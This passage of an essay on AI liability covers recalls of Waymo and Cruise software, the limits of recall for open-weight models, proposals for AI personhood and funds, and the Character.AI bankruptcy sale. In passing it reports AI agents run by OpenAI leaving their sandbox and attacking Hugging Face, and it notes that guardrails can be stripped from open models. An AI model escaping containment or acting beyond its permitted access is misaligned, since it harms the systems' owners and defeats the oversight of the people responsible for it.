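Copying can also spread a bad repair. A wheelwright who mends one cart badly endangers the people near that cart, but Waymo's inadequate repair in June went to thousands of cars, so it matters who checks the repair. After the November incidents, the DMV required Waymo to show that its corrections worked before its cars returned to the freeway. This will presumably take longer than letting Waymo decide for itself, but the cars can still use ordinary streets in the meantime.

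Recalls also depend on a better kind of investigation. The Bishopsgate jurors could see that a wheel had collapsed, but nobody could have seen by looking at the Cruise car that one part of its software would order it to pull over with a person underneath. An inquest jury that valued a ladder at 6 pence did not have to explain how to make the next climb safer. The recall form requires a company to describe both the defect and the remedy, and Waymo's includes a dated history of the incidents and its committees' decisions.

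The cost falls on the company that can make the repair, since Waymo designs the software, owns the cars and runs the service. A carter who forfeited his cart, by contrast, might have bought it from someone else and had no way to find the fault.

A suspension also puts more useful pressure on the company than a deodand did, because the losses continue until the company solves the problem. A deodand cost the owner of a cart the cart's value, whether or not he took more care afterwards. Suppose that each Waymo car would earn $20 a day from freeway trips. Keeping 4,488 cars off freeways would then cost the company about $90,000 a day, or $2.7 million a month.

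A company under that pressure may also be tempted to announce a repair too early. There is no sign that Waymo did this deliberately in June, but a company that loses money every day has a reason to interpret its own test results optimistically. That is another argument for having the regulator review them too.

### What the company tells the regulator

A recall usually begins with data that the company holds, whereas the old inquest began with a body, which was hard to hide, though the Russells tried to hide one. Cruise had the video, and Waymo's own committees reviewed the events of April and May. OpenAI had its agents' records, and the public learned whose agents they were only after the victim reported the breach in July.

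Penalties for silence help only if they are large enough. Suppose a company can keep a service that earns it $10 million a month by hiding a defect, and has a 50 per cent chance of hiding it for three months. Its expected gain is $15 million. A penalty of $2.1 million, the total Cruise paid, would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. Losing its permit might, since that would end the income. The DMV's power to suspend was probably a stronger reason for candour than any of Cruise's fines, but the DMV could use it only after officials had learned of the dragging from somebody else.

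People outside the company can sometimes supply the facts. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise drew on two public reports of cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks and two legally required crash reports. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the Waymo that tried to pass the police became widely known because another driver filmed it. Outsiders can observe a car on a public road, but nobody was in a position to film OpenAI's agents leaving their sandbox.

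The public has little say after that. At Sonning in 1841, jurors heard Brunel defend the order of the carriages and then blamed the company for it. Waymo's own Field Safety Committee and Safety Board first decided how the company should respond to its cars' mistakes, and no construction worker had a formal part in the recall process that its filing describes. Experts are better than a jury at finding a software defect, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger road workers should accept so that passengers can reach the airport sooner. A regulator could hold a public hearing on that question before lifting a restriction.

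A recall also does not compensate people who have already been hurt. The repair to Cruise's software may have protected other pedestrians, but the woman who had already been injured needed a separate claim. Of the powers described here, only the British redress notice can compensate a victim directly.

### Models already downloaded

A company that runs a model on its own computers can disable it for everyone in a moment. Once the company releases the weights, as Meta did with Llama, a regulator can stop new downloads from a site such as Hugging Face but cannot remove copies people already have. Withdrawal, in the terms of Article 3, is still possible, but recall mostly isn't. The developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants the dangerous one has no reason to switch.

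Safety advocates also worry, Perrigo reports, that users can sometimes remove such models' guardrails. In July 2026 people commonly thought the open models were three to six months behind those that attacked Hugging Face. On that estimate, models of similar ability would become free to download between late October 2026 and late January 2027. Even if OpenAI's model had been suspended, someone else could have run a similar one within a few months.

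This means a regulator can't count on correcting a mistake after a developer releases a model's weights. Waymo could release an imperfect repair in June and keep its cars off freeways in November, but a developer that publishes weights has to find the serious faults before release. That doesn't settle whether developers should release weights. Many of the companies in Nvidia's alliance signed a letter urging the US government not to ban the practice, and defenders of computer systems can use open models too.

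## Who pays: owners' liability, AI personhood and capped damages

A recall may protect other pedestrians, but one who has already been injured still needs compensation. In February 2017 the European Parliament's resolution on *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

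Because a robot can pay damages only if it has something to pay with, the resolution also listed compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered, and a public register where anyone could look up the fund behind a particular robot. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund might have their own liability limited in return. This closely resembles noxal surrender, since a contributor could lose only the contribution, just as a Roman master who knew nothing of the wrong could lose only the slave.

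### The slave's fund

The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo borrowed from Rome more directly in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), which proposed a digital *peculium*. Roman masters and fathers often let a slave or child manage some property, called a peculium. Suppose a slave named Stichus had a peculium of 5,000 sesterces to run a bakery and bought grain on credit for 8,000. The merchant could sue the master, but normally for no more than the peculium was worth. If the master had ordered the purchase himself, he owed the full price. If he had fraudulently emptied the peculium, the judge added what he had taken out back to its value.

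Pagallo thought this struck a sensible balance. One bad deal would not ruin the owner, and traders knew how much money backed the slave. An AI agent that buys supplies could have a similar fund.

This works well for contracts. A supplier who sees that an agent's fund holds £50,000 can refuse a £200,000 order or ask for payment in advance. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot has no such chance to check its fund beforehand. Roman law treated the two situations separately. The merchant's action did not cover a slave's thefts and fires, so the victim brought a noxal action instead. Using the fund to pay for accidents extends the peculium to people who never chose to deal with the machine.

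The peculium also worked without making Stichus a legal person, and in law it always belonged to his master. A legislature could likewise require a fund for each AI system without changing the system's legal status.

Supporters of electronic personality still have a reasonable case. A victim could sue one obvious defendant without having to work out which of a dozen firms had made the mistake. Businesses would know the most they could lose, as shareholders do, and might therefore use valuable systems they would otherwise think too risky.

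### A shield for the people behind it

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, For, and By the People*, accept that legislators could create electronic persons, but call the idea "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They expect people to use robots as a shield from liability, putting a risky activity in a robot's name and leaving it too little money to pay for any harm. They also doubt that anyone could hold the robot itself to account.

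Incorporating a business already gives its owners a shield of this kind. *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) concerned a pedestrian run down by a New York taxi. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares, each with two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the law then required. The state's highest court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough reason to let the victim sue Carlton personally. A robotaxi operator could split its fleet among companies in the same way today.

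So the danger is underfunding, whatever legal form the owner uses. Some of the mock jurors recruited by Nguyen and colleagues assigned part of the fault to an AI system, and real jurors might do the same if the system were a legal person. Suppose a jury assigned it 15 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 loss. If the system had no money and each defendant owed only its own share, the victim would be left $15,000 short. An adequate fund would cover that amount, but it would do so equally well if the owner were the defendant. Legal personhood for the system seems to add only protection for the owner against claims larger than the fund.

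Alexander and colleagues distinguish legal persons that the law creates, such as companies, from human beings, who exist without it. A company has only the rights the law gives it, whereas for human beings the law recognises rights that rest on human nature, such as freedom from slavery. An electronic person set up to pay damages would be of the first kind, so some people's fear that a robot with duties would go on to acquire human rights confuses the two. Alexander and colleagues also argue that treating some future AI systems as objects could make the law incoherent, but they accept that courts may be able to handle today's liability cases that way.

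On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. His objection would apply even if the robot's fund paid a family in full, because people might stop asking who had released the robot and why. A court could reduce that risk by naming the people at fault in the same judgment, though it would have less reason to look for them once the family had its money.

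The European Parliament abandoned electronic personality fairly quickly. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018, and in October 2020 Parliament declared it unnecessary in a new resolution. It instead wanted the operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable and insured, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The victims of one accident would have shared the €2 million, so the families of ten people killed together could have received at most €200,000 each on average. The caps, which the Commission never adopted, were at least better designed than the Roman one because they did not fall with the price of the machine.

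### A £30,000 precaution

Suppose a system worth £2 million has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £10 million of harm, and a precaution costing £30,000 a year would halve that chance. A fully liable owner expects to pay £100,000 a year in damages without the precaution and £50,000 with it. The precaution saves him £50,000 a year and costs £30,000, so he takes it.

An owner who can surrender the system never loses more than £2 million. His expected loss is £20,000 a year without the precaution and £10,000 with it. The precaution costs £30,000 and would save him only £10,000, so he doesn't take it. That leaves him £20,000 better off and potential victims £40,000 worse off.

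The economist Steven Shavell analysed the same effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant too poor to pay the damages a court awards, or *judgment-proof*, has too little reason to be careful. The right to surrender weakens a rich owner's incentive in the same way.

The table compares several rules, assuming that a fully liable owner can pay, that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out, and that an owner with a fund can lose no more than the fund.

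| Rule | Owner's yearly cost without the precaution | With it | Does he take it? | What victims can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | £100,000 | £80,000 | Yes | £10 million |
| Surrender | £20,000 | £40,000 | No | A system worth £2 million |
| Required fund of £4 million | £40,000 | £50,000 | No | £4 million |
| Required fund of £8 million | £80,000 | £70,000 | Yes | £8 million |
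| Insurance, with a discount for the precaution | £100,000 | £80,000 | Yes | £10 million |
| Insurance, at one price for everybody | £100,000 | £130,000 | No | £10 million |

With a required fund, the precaution saves the owner 0.5 per cent of the fund each year. The saving reaches £30,000 when the fund is £6 million. With a smaller fund, victims receive something, but the owner still does not take the precaution.

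Surrender also encourages people to run systems that do more harm than good. If this system earns its owner £60,000 a year, he would switch it off if he were liable in full, because it would cost him £80,000 even with the precaution. With a right to surrender, it costs him only £20,000, so he keeps it running, although it does £100,000 of harm in an average year.

The figures for surrender may be too high, because they assume that the system is still worth £2 million after the accident. Buyers might pay much less for software that has just caused a disaster. An owner who kept a copy would lose even less.

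A separate fund for every system would be expensive. If the owner has to keep £8 million in safe bonds that earn two percentage points less than his business would, he loses £160,000 a year, which is more than the system's expected harm. Insurance is cheaper because one pool of money covers many systems, and only a few of them should fail in any year.

But insurance has to be compulsory to work. An owner who can escape further liability by surrendering the system would not pay £100,000 to cover an expected loss of £20,000. The insurer also has to find out whether he has taken the precaution. If careful and careless owners pay the same premium, insurance gives them even less reason to be careful than surrender did. Making the owner bear the first £2 million of any loss would only restore the incentive he had under surrender. A discount for passing an inspection would encourage more care, provided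 the inspection measured something related to the danger.

The pool can also fail if thousands of customers use the same model, because all of them may claim at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, partly because of this danger.

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offers one solution to a similar problem in nuclear power. Each operator must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, every operator contributes, up to a cap. AI developers could share losses in the same way, which would give each a reason to complain about a careless competitor. The cap would still leave some of the worst losses with victims or taxpayers.

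Britain has already legislated for compulsory insurance without making the machine a legal person. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim before the companies settle whether the software was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

### Laws that refuse the machine as a defendant

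Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt to book a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

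The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But its reasoning is hard to fault. Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and customers had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another.

California has put the same idea into law. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This addresses the most tempting version of the responsibility gap, but it does not create strict liability, so anyone suing for negligence must still prove that the defendant was careless. Defendants can also still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that another person shares the fault.

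Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for AI. Utah's law denies it to plants, bodies of water and the weather as well. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or running a company.

These bans prevent an electronic person from taking the blame, but they do little to ensure that there is enough money to pay damages. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law may already let a program control a limited liability company with no human members. Even without such an arrangement, an owner can put an AI system into an ordinary company with $5,000 in the bank, and the bans do not prevent this.

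In 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. The rule covers only claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that automated technology materially influenced, so it would not apply to a chatbot that encouraged a suicide.

Suppose a biased hiring program costs an applicant $100,000, and a court finds the developer 60 per cent at fault and the employer that used it 40 per cent. If each owes only its own share and the employer is bankrupt, the applicant collects $60,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the applicant could collect all $100,000 from the developer, which would then have to pursue the employer for its share. Limiting each company to its own share is fair to the companies, but the victim bears the risk that one of them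 cannot pay.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes furthest in helping victims. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

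The old 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items, as long as the cap was at least 70 million ecus (the ecu was a forerunner of the euro). The new directive drops this option, which matters for AI because every copy of a model is an identical item.

Victims must still show that they suffered a harm the directive covers. Covered harms include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Neither Moffatt's lost discount nor discrimination against a job applicant would qualify. In many countries a manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Above all, the directive cannot make an insolvent company pay.

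### Character.AI changes hands

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app let people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a chatbot had exploited him sexually and strengthened his wish to die. Garcia could sue over his death because American states have laws like England's Fatal Accidents Act. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that the case was settled and dismissed in October 2026.

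Other claims remained, including a suit Kentucky had filed in January, which Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. On 12 October the company filed for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational troubles (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

Under Roman law, if a slave harmed someone and was then sold, the victim could sue the buyer. The same rule applied to Character.AI would let a victim sue whoever bought it. American law outside bankruptcy sometimes has a similar rule, called *successor liability*. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder after the firm that made it had sold its business and dissolved. California's Supreme Court let him sue the buyer, which was still making the same line of ladders.

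A bankruptcy sale is meant to prevent claims from following a product to its buyer. The company announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it would sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. The buyer gets the product, and people with claims against the seller share the sale price.

In November a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC signed a contract to buy the app. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the firm was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as an opening bidder. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Character.AI tried to keep the firm's backer secret, but the judge made it name Octave Advisors.

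Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million and agreed to take on certain liabilities. But according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the contract required the court order approving the sale to find that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" from before the sale closed. The order also had to let users' chats move to the buyer without fresh consent. The buyer would therefore receive the record of what a chatbot had said to a child without being liable for it.

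The auction on 1 December raised the price. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the winning bid from Smirks and Pangs at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company owns. The judge had not yet approved either sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The final order could differ from the November contract.

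### What the families lose

Suppose the two sales bring in $52 million, injured families are owed $60 million and other creditors are owed $90 million, ignoring fees and secured lenders. The sale prices come from the case, but the amounts owed are hypothetical.

| Rule | Families receive | Other creditors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Free and clear sale, with everyone sharing the proceeds | $20.8 million | $31.2 million |
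| Roman rule, with the $32 million platform answering to the families first | $32 million | $20 million |

If the platform's buyer owed the families the full $60 million, with no right to surrender the platform instead, nobody would pay $32 million for it. The company would probably have to close the app, and both groups would share whatever was left. This is the best argument for selling free and clear. It justifies limiting what the buyer owes, but not ranking the families alongside a software supplier. Unlike the families, a supplier could have asked for payment in advance, as a grain merchant could have with Stichus.

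The law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) explains that claimants in these cases may have to seek payment from the pool of money for creditors, because courts that allow such sales often forbid claimants to pursue the buyer. That works badly for people who do not yet know they have a claim. For example, a parent might discover a child's conversations two years later, when the pool is empty.

Another firm, Barclay Damon, warns buyers that a sale removes only claims that count as "interests" in the assets, and lists mass injury claims by people unknown at the time of the sale among the risks. Courts differ on which claims count. In 2003 the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges let American Airlines buy Trans World Airlines free of employees' discrimination claims, a broad reading of the word that favours Smirks and Pangs.

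The General Motors (GM) bankruptcy is a more hopeful precedent for the families. In 2009 the company sold its business to a new GM without telling drivers about a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York held that the sale could not bar the claims of drivers who had received no proper notice. That ruling does not bind the judge in Delaware, but the principle is sound. Character.AI can send a notice to every account holder, but one sent to a 13-year-old's account may never reach the parents.

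The protection would end when the sale closed, so anyone harmed by the chatbot in January could sue the new owner. But the company promises adult users that their characters and chat histories will carry on "without interruption". Suppose a man has talked to the same character since August and harms himself in February. His lawyers would blame the chatbot's replies in January and February, while the buyer would blame the previous five months. A court could reasonably hold the buyer responsible for continuing a conversation that it could have recognised as dangerous from its records.

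State governments have concentrated on the data and the models. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale, and the company now says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. But Jones points out that deleting the chats does not remove what a model learned from them. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI used children's disclosures to improve its model without proper parental consent. In November the states asked the judge to exclude from the sale models trained on sensitive data, citing the FTC's deletion orders against Everalbum and WW. The data should be traceable, because the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from.

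Excluding a model from the sale might protect children's privacy, but it would also lower the platform's price and leave less money to pay injured families. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the value of AI assets at auction is likely to depend on what the bankrupt company owns. If Character.AI had no right to the data, its creditors were never entitled to the value the data added, though the families among them would still receive less.

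Compulsory insurance would have avoided much of this conflict. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of the money went to shareholders. This was not necessarily improper, but money paid to shareholders is no longer available to compensate later victims. An insurance policy could still have paid the families after the company failed and someone else bought the app.

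Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is running, and a bankrupt company soon stops paying premiums. To help a parent who finds the conversations two years later, the law would have to require a policy that covers harm done during its term, however late the claim is made.
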